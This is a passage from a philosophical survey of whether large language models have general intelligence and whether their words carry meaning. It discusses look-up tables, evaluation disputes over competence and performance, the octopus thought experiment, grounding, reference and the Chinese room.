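1. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
2. Equally good evidence deserves the same verdict, whether it comes from a person or a machine.
3. Current language models supply evidence that is at least as good.
4. So we should credit them with general intelligence.

They support the third premise with three tiers of evidence.

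| Tier | What it asks for | Do current models meet it, according to Chen and colleagues? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | They don't claim this, and few humans meet it either |

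For the first tier, Johnson mentions a 2025 Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.

Chen and colleagues add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on "much weaker evidence" than this. They are clearly right, since very few people have won an olympiad medal. But this may support their argument less than they think, because we need little evidence about a new neighbour when we already know a great deal about human beings.

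### Maudlin's look-up table

*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, discusses the commentary. In a comment on the post, the philosopher Tim Maudlin made two objections. The first is to the definition, because a large enough look-up table could in principle give a good typed reply to anything a person might type. The table could do every task that works through a keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent.

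In 1981, Ned Block described a machine that would pass an hour-long Turing test by looking up its replies. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. Block thought the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

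Nobody could build this machine. If the judge could choose from 1,000 sentences at each turn, a table covering 30 turns would need 1,000^30, or 10^90, entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin says the size is irrelevant. He is right as far as the definition goes, because a single possible counterexample refutes a definition.

The size does matter when the question is about an actual model. A language model with a trillion parameters takes up a few terabytes, so it can't contain a stored reply to every conversation. When it correctly answers a question nobody has asked before, it must be using a more compact method than Block's, though that method may be shallow. In a later comment, Maudlin says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being bigger than the visible universe. That assumes the models are unintelligent,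 which Chen and colleagues deny.

They could also keep the argument without the definition. Behaviour can be good evidence of general intelligence even if Block's machine would behave well without it, just as a fever is good evidence of an infection even though some fevers have other causes.

Maudlin's second objection is about that evidence, and it is stronger. He thinks we attribute intelligence to other people because it best explains their behaviour, given everything else we know, including that they have human brains and aren't reading the answers off a phone. We also know that a computer did not grow up or go to school. He compares this with judging whether a piece of fruit grew on a plant. A glance is usually enough in a grocery store, but it would not be if you knew that many people were making convincing imitations.

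A little probability shows how much this can matter. The odds that something is generally intelligent, after we observe its behaviour, are

odds before × P(behaviour if it is generally intelligent) / P(behaviour if it isn't)

The same ten minutes of sensible talk can justify different verdicts about a person and a program, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the odds that a stranger on a train is generally intelligent are 99 to 1 before she speaks, and that she is ten times as likely to talk sensibly if she is generally intelligent as if she is not. After ten minutes of sensible talk, the odds rise to 990 to 1, a credence of about 0.999. Suppose the odds for a program start at 1 to 9. Because its makers trained it on vast amounts of human conversation, it might well talk sensibly without being generally intelligent, so suppose sensible talk is only twice as likely if it is.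 The same ten minutes then raise the odds to 2 to 9, a credence of about 0.18.

The phrase "equally good evidence" in the second premise can therefore mean two things. If it means evidence that gives equal support, the second premise is hard to deny, but defending the third requires showing that the models' behaviour gives as much support as a person's would. If it means the same behaviour, the third premise is much easier to establish, but the second is false.

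Chen and colleagues can answer that they have far more than ten minutes of talk. Ten independent pieces of evidence that each doubled the program's odds would raise them from 1:9 to about 114:1. But if imitation of the training text would explain all ten successes, they are not independent, and the tenth adds very little to the first.

Someone who doubts that a machine is intelligent can also examine its internal workings. A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, points to studies that trace the internal steps by which language models pick up a new pattern from a prompt. He thinks these steps are hard to explain as just blending training examples. If facts about how a machine produces its output are evidence, as Maudlin says, they can count for the machine's intelligence as well as against it.

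### The same property on different evidence

Asking for more evidence from machines than from humans is not always a double standard. Suppose Carla and Dev both score 95 in a chemistry exam, and their teacher finds out that Dev had practised on a leaked copy. She asks him to sit a new paper because his 95 is weaker evidence that he knows chemistry, which is what she wants from both students. If he does well on the new paper and she then says that nobody knows chemistry without having discovered a compound, she is applying a double standard, because she never required that of Carla.

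Chen and colleagues have a good case against critics who do what the teacher does at the end. Johnson reports their complaint that industry leaders expect perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, none of which we expect of individual people. Maudlin's point about fruit is more like the request for a new paper. He can mean the same thing by "intelligent" for people and machines and still want more evidence from the machine, because he knows of more ways it could have produced the behaviour without being intelligent.

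One way to tell the two apart is to ask the critic what further observation would satisfy her. The teacher could name one at first. When another commenter asked Maudlin whether a machine's performance alone could ever be good enough, he said no. That needn't be a double standard, since he would also refuse to credit a person who was reading the answers off a phone. But he then has to say which facts about a machine's workings would count in its favour. He asks for a process "appropriately similar" to ours, so his standard depends almost entirely on what "appropriately" means. He would more readily credit a silicon-based alien, because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did, so he isn't objecting to the material.

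### Transfer to new situations

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus deny the third premise in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of a reply they published in *Nature*. They say a benchmark tests a narrow ability under controlled conditions and is weak evidence of how a system will cope with anything new. Companies also train models on the tests themselves, or on artificial data that closely resembles them. In medical studies they cite, models still answered accurately when key information was missing, probably by relying on something else in the question, but became unstable after minor changes to the questions.

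Salvaggio (2026) goes further in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, arguing that it is circular to test for thought by checking whether text looks thoughtful, because engineers build language models to produce such text. "Circular" seems too strong. Schools also teach to the exam, which makes a good mark less informative but not worthless, and examiners deal with the problem by setting questions that students haven't seen.

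Chen and colleagues can point to unseen questions too, because the mathematical olympiad sets new problems every year. After both pieces appeared in *Nature*, Astra also learned ARC Prize's games without instructions, which is some evidence of transfer. But olympiad problems and games have fixed rules and a clear right answer. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also ask about situations where nobody has decided what counts as success, and an olympiad medal is weak evidence of ability in those situations.

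Some of their other evidence is less convincing. They cite an estimate that AI will raise total productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a finding that few firms earn much from it. Capable AI could still produce small gains, because firms can be slow to change how they work, and even a brilliant new employee would earn a company little without access to its files.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe a comparison in which people and language models judged the reliability of various news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as the people, but they stayed confident when the evidence was thin or conflicting, while the people hedged or withheld judgment. They conclude that similar outputs can hide different processes. They are right, but the difference showed up in what the models wrote. A tester who looks at confidence as well as the verdict can find it from behaviour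 alone, so the study is stronger evidence against careless testing than against the first premise.

### "Almost all" cognitive tasks

Daniel Story, in another comment on Daily Nous, calls the commentary's definition "shifty" because it is human-centred only when that favours language models. The definition measures a system by the cognitive tasks that humans can do. But when critics object that language models have no bodies, Chen and colleagues call the objection anthropocentric bias and say that we would consider a disembodied alien who talked to us by radio intelligent. Story replies that the alien might be intelligent and still not meet their definition, because controlling a body is among the abilities that humans have.

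The natural answer is that the definition says "almost all", so a system can miss a few tasks. Chen and colleagues mention Stephen Hawking, whose paralysis did not reduce his intelligence. Will Conner, commenting on the same post, objects that Hawking had a body and aims of his own. He adds that the radio alien seems intelligent to us, but that this doesn't show it is *generally* intelligent.

The qualifier "almost all" can accommodate any one exception. But Chen and colleagues excuse several, including the models' slow learning and their lack of independent goals, which they compare to the Oracle of Delphi speaking only when consulted. Since they think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, they cannot say when there are too many exceptions. They could drop the informal definition and rely on breadth and depth alone, but then they would have to say which domains count and how much.

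Their defence of slow learning is the weakest of these. They say that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year, but this shows only that the two are equally good at chess. Most people would still suspect that the faster learner was more gifted, and they would be right under Chollet's efficiency-based definition if both had started with the same knowledge.

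### Competence and performance

The failures that critics of language models often cite can mislead as easily as successes. Psychologists and linguists distinguish *competence* from *performance*, following Noam Chomsky's work in 1965. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. For example, a student can perform well without competence by cheating, or know the subject but perform badly because of panic.

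Millière and Rathkopf think researchers are quick to say that a language model passed a test without really having the ability, and slow to say that it failed despite having it. They use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of the ability, when something else in the test may have caused it. This is one of two forms of what they call anthropocentric bias, which is judging models by human standards without a good reason.

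A model can fail a test because of how the question is worded. To find out whether a model knows a grammatical rule, a tester can ask it which is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". She can also check which sentence the model gives the higher probability, without asking it anything. Models often do better on the second test because it doesn't require them to make a judgment about grammar. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) makes the same point. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example, a test of whether a model can tell that someone holds a false belief. A model may be unable to answer in the required format and still give the right continuation the higher probability.

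A model may also need more computation than the tester allows. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model, Huginn, that was given a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars but needed larger jars because "the ____ were too big". After a few internal steps it preferred "jars" for the gap, but with more steps it switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks". Finally, one process inside a model can interfere with another. A small network that has learned a general method for a type of sum may still give wrong answers for a while because memorised answers get in the way.

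Almost any failure could be blamed on conditions that were not ideal, so this excuse needs a limit. Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is separate from the ability the test is meant to measure. Letting a student use a calculator is fair in a physics exam, but not in a test of mental arithmetic. Someone who has to rely on a model may care more about how it performs in the conditions they will use it in than about its competence.

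### Nested sentences

Millière and Rathkopf's example of unfair conditions began with sentences such as "The dogs that the boy near the trees feeds are barking." A reader has to match "feeds" with "boy" and "are" with "dogs", despite the other nouns in between. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) had found that an earlier kind of neural network could handle only one level of this nesting.

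Yair Lakretz and his colleagues then tested four Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, in a 2021 preprint, *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*. When the inner verb stood close to its subject, as in "the boy feeds", the models were nearly perfect and beat earlier human results. When three words such as "near the trees" separated the two, the models preferred the wrong verb more often than the right one. In the published version, *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (2022), Lakretz and his colleagues called the models' handling of syntax brittle compared with that of humans.

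In 2023 Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people in these comparisons had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had been given the sentences without preparation. He put a few worked examples in the prompt to give the models something like the same preparation. Millière and Rathkopf report that the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than anyone had tested on people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds that people may also need some practice to handle the hardest sentences.

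The original experiment had therefore compared trained people with untrained models, so its result was a poor guide to which could learn the construction. Lampinen also used larger models than the GPT-2 family Lakretz had tested, so the examples in the prompt may not account for the whole improvement. But his study still removes the main reason for thinking that people have an ability here that language models lack.

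### Letter strings

A dispute about letter puzzles has been harder to settle. A typical puzzle shows *a b c d* changing to *a b c e* and asks for the same change to *i j k l*. Most people answer *i j k m*. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) that GPT-3 could solve such puzzles without any training on them, and that it beat the average score of 57 university students on most types.

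The ordinary alphabet is all over the internet, so critics wondered whether the model was relying on familiar sequences. Hodel and West's *Response* (2023) put the alphabet in a random order, printed the new order above each puzzle, and found that GPT-3 did much worse than people. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made a larger set, with 28 shuffled alphabets and several made of symbols. They also changed two other kinds of puzzle that Webb's team had used, one that involves filling a blank in a grid of numbers and another that involves picking the story most like a given one.

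| Puzzle | People | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simplest letter puzzles, all alphabets together | 75% | 45% |
| Hardest letter puzzles | 26% | 20% |
| Number grids, blank always in the last square | 72% | 81% |
| Number grids, blank in a random square | 77% | 48% |
| Stories, right answer listed first | 78% | 100% |
| Stories, right answer listed second | 78% | 72% |

The position of the blank in the grids and the order of the stories affected GPT-4's performance but barely affected people's. The story results rest on only 18 puzzles, but the 33-point drop on the grids comes from well over a thousand trials. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models often lack the robust reasoning that people have.

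In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) argued that language models do poorly on shuffled-alphabet puzzles because they are bad at counting. A solver has to count to work out each letter's position. When the researchers gave the puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, it used code to find the positions without being told to, and did about as well as people.

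Lewis and Mitchell answered that nobody needs to know that *b* is the sixth letter to see which letter comes after it. They had also checked that the models could identify neighboring letters in the new alphabets. GPT-4 named the next letter every time and the previous letter at least 97% of the time. Millière and Rathkopf partly agree with Webb. They say that people must also keep track of how many steps to take along the alphabet, but have less trouble doing so because they can look back at the printed list.

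Counting is a better explanation for puzzles that skip a letter than for the simplest ones, which need only one step. It also can't explain the number grids, because moving the blank adds nothing to count, and GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine cases Lewis and Mitchell checked.

Another weakness of Webb's experiment is that the plain version of GPT-4 was told to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length. The second version's success might have come from the reasoning as much as from the counting. That would still be auxiliary oversight, but with a different cause. The same explanation would apply to Lewis and Mitchell's results, since their participants had 20 to 30 minutes for 14 letter puzzles and the models had to answer at once. Lewis and Mitchell chose those conditions because they were testing a claim by Webb's team about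 immediate answers. That was a fair test of the claim, but it doesn't show what GPT-4 could have done with time to reason.

### Different ways of getting the answer

The version of GPT-4 that wrote code did not solve the puzzles as people do, as Webb's team acknowledge. The second bias Millière and Rathkopf describe, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is the assumption that any real difference from the human method shows that a model's method isn't general. They imagine a model that has learned an addition procedure that works for all numbers but isn't the one people use. That model can add, whereas one that had only memorised a huge table of sums could not, because it would fail on any sum outside the table.

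Their reason for dismissing the table doesn't apply to Block's machine, whose table is stipulated to cover everything that could come up in its hour of conversation. Anyone who denies that this machine is intelligent has to object to the process itself, as Maudlin does. But any table in a system that could actually exist will have gaps, and a tester can look for them.

Lewis and Mitchell make two objections to the code. The first, that turning letters into numbers violates the spirit of puzzles whose inventors wanted to keep arithmetic out, may look like chauvinism. The second is that the code helped less when the task was to sort or repair a sequence. This objection is about how general the method is, and it would count equally against a person who used it. The news-source comparison is similar, because a judge who ignores how thin the evidence is will make worse decisions whether or not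 people share the fault.

Millière and Rathkopf accept that researchers have to begin with human abilities, since those are the ones they know best, but object to including human biology in the definition of an ability. If addition were defined as requiring neurons, no computer could add, and no experiment would be needed to show it.

### Newer comparisons

The models in both disputes are old, and more recent studies have tried to design fairer comparisons. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) gave people and models the same instructions and tested some models at both low and high reasoning effort, but the people played a graphical version of the game and the models a text version. Exact matching isn't always possible or even desirable. A blind student, for example, needs an exam in braille to have the same chance as her classmates.

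*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) asked three reasoning models to solve coloured-grid puzzles and state the rule they had used. Asking for the rule gives testers more information than the score alone. A correct grid with a wrong or irrelevant rule suggests that the model used a shortcut that happened to work. If the rule is correct but the grid is wrong, the model seems to have understood the puzzle and made a mistake in applying the rule.

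People's mistakes need to be interpreted as carefully as machines' mistakes. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people with 25 language models on everyday reasoning. One group of participants revisited each question they had got wrong and had to justify their answer. Someone who repeats a wrong answer and gives a reason for it probably wasn't guessing.

A model's failure cannot always be blamed on the test. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 32,767 for fifteen. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed as the puzzle grew; DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18% of attempts with eight disks and none with nine. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*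 (2025) objected that the models had to write out every move. When several of them were asked instead for a short program that would solve the fifteen-disk puzzle, they nearly always succeeded.

However, the program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could be reciting it. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) retested models with up to eight disks and enough room for the whole answer, and found that length was not the main obstacle. *The Illusion of Thinking* also reports that performance collapsed on a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. So a lack of space doesn't seem to have been the models' only problem. This doesn't show that they did worse than people, many of whom would make a mistake somewhere in the 255 moves that eight disks require.

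Control questions can rule out some other explanations for a model's failure. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested people and models in several languages on sentences containing "if". The two groups did equally well on control items. On items that required working out what a speaker would mean beyond the literal words, people stayed about as accurate, but the models' accuracy dropped sharply. Since the models could handle the controls, the test format probably doesn't explain the gap, which is therefore better evidence of a real difference in ability than the first results on nested sentences were.

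## Standards for meaning and understanding

The experiment with "if" tested whether models can work out what a speaker means. Some philosophers and linguists have a more basic doubt about whether the words a model produces mean anything at all, except to the people who read them.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Some ants at a picnic leave tracks that happen to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Your friend Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. Luke is wrong, because Gödel proved this, but he has still said something about Peano, while the ants have said nothing about anyone. The question is whether a language model that prints the sentence is more like Luke or the ants. Specialists have been split on closely related questions. *Agentic Large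 Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which about half the researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

A sentence can have a meaning even if the speaker doesn't understand it. A tourist who reads aloud from a Hungarian phrase book produces a meaningful sentence, though he may have no idea what it means. The proposed conditions for meaning something by a word range from modest to very demanding. The table shows what each would require for the word "coconut".

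| Condition | What it requires for "coconut" |
| --- | --- |
| The right role among other expressions | Connecting the word properly with "palm", "milk", "shell" and so on |
| Reference through a chain of use | Using the word as part of a community whose use of it goes back to coconuts |
| Connection to perception and action | Being able to recognise a coconut, or to do something with one |
| Communicative intention | Using the word in order to get something across to somebody |
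| Conscious understanding | Being aware of what the word means |

One way to check a condition for meaning is to apply it to people. If an ordinary speaker plainly means something by a word but fails the condition, the condition is too strong for ordinary meaning, and requiring it of a machine would be Papert's superhuman human fallacy. The test can't show that a condition is necessary, since everyone might happen to meet a condition that meaning doesn't depend on.

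### The octopus

Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that language models have no access to meaning. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents:

M ⊆ E × I

Here *E* is the set of expressions in a language and *I* is the set of communicative intents. *M* contains every pair (*e*, *i*) such that a speaker can use the expression *e* to convey the intent *i*. If someone carrying a heavy box shouts "Door!", the expression is "door" and the intent is that you should open it. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. The argument goes roughly as follows:

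1. Meaning relates expressions to communicative intents, which are about something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only expressions.
3. Nothing can learn a relation from data that show only one side of it.
4. So a model trained only on expressions can't learn meaning.

Bender and Koller support the third premise with a story. Two people, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding patterns and learns to predict how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. Then A writes that a bear is chasing her and that she has only some sticks, and asks what to do. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, so Bender and Koller think it can't give her useful advice.

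Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, reply that the octopus fails because it has overheard only two people. They suggest that if it had also tapped a transatlantic internet cable and read the world's web traffic for 20 years, it might have something sensible to say about sticks and bears. Today's chatbots support this reply, since they give reasonable advice about bears.

Bender and Koller can answer that the advice is only more text, and that an octopus that sends it still doesn't know what a bear is. They may be right, but their story was meant to show the octopus's ignorance through its failure to help. If the octopus can help, the story no longer supports the third premise, and they need another reason for it.

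The third premise is doubtful as a general claim about learning. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, point out that people can work out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, because gravity produced the movement. Human concepts likewise produced the text that models learn from. They cite a study in which a model trained only on text recovered much of the structure of colour space, such as which colours are close to one another. In another study they cite, models needed only a few examples to line up their structure with the real one.

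Text alone still did not supply those few examples. A map with no labels shows how far apart the towns are, but you need to know where a couple of them are before you can use it to get anywhere. Bender and Koller could therefore accept that text contains a great deal of information about the world and still say that the model has learned how words relate to each other but not what they refer to. Whether that is enough for meaning depends on which of the five conditions we require.

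### Role among other expressions

Piantadosi and Hill defend a version of *conceptual role theory*, according to which a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts. Reference, the link between a word and the thing it stands for, is only one part of a concept's role, and some concepts lack it. Nobody has ever seen an aphid-sized accordion, and a perpetual motion machine is impossible, but both phrases mean something.

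Their best example is "postage stamp". A country could have stamps made of glass, stamps too small to see, or stamps that exist only as records on a computer. You would recognise all of these as stamps although you have never thought of them before, so a list of the stamps you have met can't determine your concept. They share a role, which is roughly that someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered.

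Whether a model meets this condition depends on how its internal states relate to one another, which we can't determine just from knowing that it was trained to predict words. Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence that the relations inside models increasingly resemble those in human judgments. But much of this evidence concerns similarity, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that conceptual role theories traditionally require sensitivity to inference as well. For example, "hot" and "cold" appear in much the same sentences, so a system that tracked only similarity would treat them as closely related, but someone who knows what they mean also knows that if the soup is hot, it isn't cold.

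Current models make that inference easily, and many harder ones. They seem to meet the condition for much of ordinary vocabulary, though not perfectly. Piantadosi and Hill claim no more than that, and they expect senses and a body to make a model's concepts richer.

An example from Putnam suggests that, for people, a word's meaning depends on more than its role in their thinking. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech. To him, each was a big tree that loses its leaves, so the two words had almost the same role in his thinking. But if he had pointed at an elm and said "That's a beech", he would have been wrong, so his word "beech" still stood for beeches. A condition that required him to know the difference would be too strong. Piantadosi and Hill could say that the role of "elm" includes "whatever experts call an elm", in which case part of the role depends on other people.

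### Reference through a chain of use

Putnam and Saul Kripke explained such cases by factors outside the speaker's head. On this *externalist* view, a word can refer to something because a chain of use leads back to it. Someone names a baby Peano, other people pick up the name from them, and eventually it reaches a student who has read one sentence about him. Luke's only substantive belief about Peano is false, and it describes Gödel. He still refers to Peano because he got the name through a chain of speakers that goes back to Peano. Putnam thought that ordinary speakers also defer to experts when they use the names of trees.

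Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to language models, in response to the usual sceptical argument that models receive only strings of symbols, and that symbols alone don't determine what they stand for. The strings in the training data came from people who were using them to talk about things. If Luke can refer to Peano after reading one sentence, it isn't obvious why a model trained on the same sentence can't.

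Mandelkern and Linzen's "Do Language Models' Words Refer?" does not claim to prove that they do. It leaves open whether a model belongs to the community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. In its thought experiment, Izzy has been shut in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with anyone is through a screen that responds to his brainwaves, and he gradually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would say he has joined our linguistic community and can refer to Peano, although he has never perceived anything beyond the screen.

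Izzy is a good counterexample to the claim that reference requires direct contact with the outside world. He is less helpful for deciding whether a model belongs to the community, since we probably count him as a member partly because he has a human brain and badly wants to get out.

Other philosophers have disputed whether a model's uses of names are connected to human chains of communication. Steffen Koch used Kripke's theory to argue that the names in a model's output have their standard referents. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls Koch's strategy needlessly controversial. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies the connection to human chains of communication but still allows that a model's sentences can be true or false. The terms "design intention" and "derivative reference" in its subtitle suggest that the meaning comes from what the designers intended.

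A chain of use may also be too easy to satisfy. The word "Peano" in a photocopy refers to Peano, but nobody thinks the photocopier meant anything by it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider the view that language models are like photocopiers in this respect and that even their new sentences inherit meaning from human text. They think new names are a problem for this view. Suppose a model suggests the name "Brindle Tam" for a beetle someone has just described, and keeps using it. No human had used the name before, so the model can't have inherited the link between the name and the beetle. Lederman and Mahowald say such cases would be easy to explain if models had beliefs, desires and intentions. A defender of the photocopier view might reply that the person who accepts the name, not the model, attaches it to the beetle.

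Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a model's words refer, not whether the model itself refers to anything. They make a good case that the words are unlike tracks in the sand that happen to look like writing. Their argument doesn't establish whether the model does any more than a photocopier, which reproduces words that refer without itself referring to anything.

### Connection to perception and action

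In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to further entries, so the learner never finds out what the symbols refer to. Harnad called this the *symbol grounding problem* and thought the solution was to connect some of the symbols to the senses.

Language models turn each word or part of a word into a *vector*, a long list of numbers. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, think Harnad's problem also arises for these vectors. They separate five things that people call grounding: a representation's link to the thing it represents, to the senses, to other representations, to a store of knowledge, or to the understanding that two speakers build up in a conversation. They argue that only the first, *referential grounding*, solves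 Harnad's problem.

According to the published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), an internal state has referential grounding if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about something in the world, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the job of carrying that information. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping. The second condition applies the same idea to states that carry information.

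Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models can meet both conditions. The text used to train them carries information about the world because people who live in the world wrote it. As for selection, after training a model to predict text, companies *fine-tune* it, which means training it further to give helpful and accurate answers. If an internal state helps the model say correctly that Canberra is Australia's capital, fine-tuning for accuracy will tend to keep that state because of the information it carries about Australia. In a blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient. Connecting a language model to a robot does not help give its words meaning unless training has also shaped the model's internal states to guide what the robot does.

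Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that a state can represent something in a system that has no mind and understands nothing. One commenter on the post objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that adding causal complexity doesn't help, but the thermometer comparison doesn't contradict what Coelho Mollo and Millière claim.

More worryingly, fine-tuning may select for something other than the truth. Human raters often judge which answer is better, and they can be wrong. If they think Sydney is the capital of Australia, training will favour a state that tracks what they believe. So the argument works best where something independent of the raters checks the answers, as when a program has to run or a game move has to be legal. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters here,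 but argues that the problem is still unsolved.

People blind from birth offer a test of the stronger demand that a speaker must have perceived what a word stands for. In *Knowledge of Animal Appearance among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared 20 adults blind from birth with two groups of sighted adults, of 20 and 35. The participants ordered animals by size and height and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. In two further tasks, they picked the odd one out by shape and chose the right texture.

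The blind and sighted participants agreed substantially about everything except colour, which was the feature sighted people found easiest to put into words. If blind people learned about animals mainly by remembering sentences such as "elephants are grey", they should have known colour best. The researchers concluded that blind people work out much of an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives.

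A later study from Bedny's group, *Shared Understanding of Color among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021), found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups reasoned about colour in similar ways. They thought two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to share a colour than two cars were, and gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they do.

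A blind person can use the word "yellow" meaningfully, so a condition that requires perception of yellow things is too strong. But the people in these studies could hear, touch and move, and had learned most of their other words using those abilities. So the findings don't rule out a weaker condition, that a speaker needs some perceptual contact with the world to mean anything at all. A model with no sensors and no body would fail this condition, while the newer models that learn from images and from moving robots might meet it.

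### Communicative intention

Bender and Koller's definition makes intention one half of meaning. Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye go further in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* (2025). They argue that words can't have even a literal meaning without the right kind of intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have such intentions. They reject both the externalist and conceptual-role replies. They accept that a model's output seems meaningful and that people can learn true things from it, as they can learn the time from a clock, which has no intentions.

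Mandelkern and Linzen think it matters which intention we have in mind. Luke intends to talk about the person who proved that arithmetic is incomplete but ends up talking about Peano, so that intention doesn't settle what his word refers to. More plausibly, a speaker must intend, at least implicitly, to use the word as their linguistic community does. Small children can refer to things without ever thinking about linguistic communities, so this intention can't require explicit reflection. Ants lack even this minimal intention. Whether models have it is an open question, and Mandelkern and Linzen warn against requiring more of them than of a child.

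There is some evidence that models plan what they write. In 2022, Piantadosi and Hill thought that models probably plan in some implicit sense. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets and found that it had often settled on possible rhyming words before starting the second line. When they suppressed one of those words, the model wrote a line that led to a different rhyme. This is a kind of planning, and it weakens the idea that a model only looks one word ahead. But planning to end a line with "rabbit" is not the same as intending to tell someone about a rabbit.

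Sahlgren and Carlsson raise a different objection to the condition. A simple program that phones restaurants to book tables has a plan and can sort replies into a few categories of intent. They argue that if intention is what counts, this program understands language better than a model with near-human scores on reading tests. Bender and Koller can fairly answer that the program recognizes only a handful of intents and couldn't handle an unexpected reply, such as that the kitchen was on fire. Sahlgren and Carlsson also observed in 2021 that a language model has no will of its own and produces text only when someone prompts it. Developers have since built agents that pursue a goal for hours, which weakens this point, though people usually supply the goal.

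A speaker's intentions may matter for only one kind of meaning. The philosopher Emma Borg argued in *Minimal Semantics* (2004) that the literal meaning of a sentence depends on its words and grammar, and that a hearer can grasp it without working out what the speaker intends. Her later paper *LLMs, Turing Tests and Chinese Rooms* (2025) examines the features that sceptics about language models think ground meaning, especially a robust relation between signs and objects.

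If her earlier view is right, the tourist's Hungarian sentence is literally meaningful whatever he intended, and a model's sentence could be too. This fits the way we treat human mistakes. Someone who tries to say in Spanish that she is embarrassed, but says "I'm pregnant" instead, has still said that she is pregnant. But we can't learn what she meant from the sentence alone. We have to know something about her, just as we have to know something about a model to tell whether it means anything by a sentence.

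### The Chinese room

John Searle thought that no program could understand anything merely by running. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) he imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He doesn't know any Chinese, but the rules tell him which symbols to pass back according to their shapes. The rules are so good that his answers look like those of a native speaker. Searle says he would not understand a word, although he would be doing everything a computer does when it runs the same program.

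He later set out the argument in premises:

1. Programs are formal, which means that they operate on symbols by their shape.
2. Minds have contents, so a thought is about something.
3. Operating on symbols by their shape is not enough for content.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

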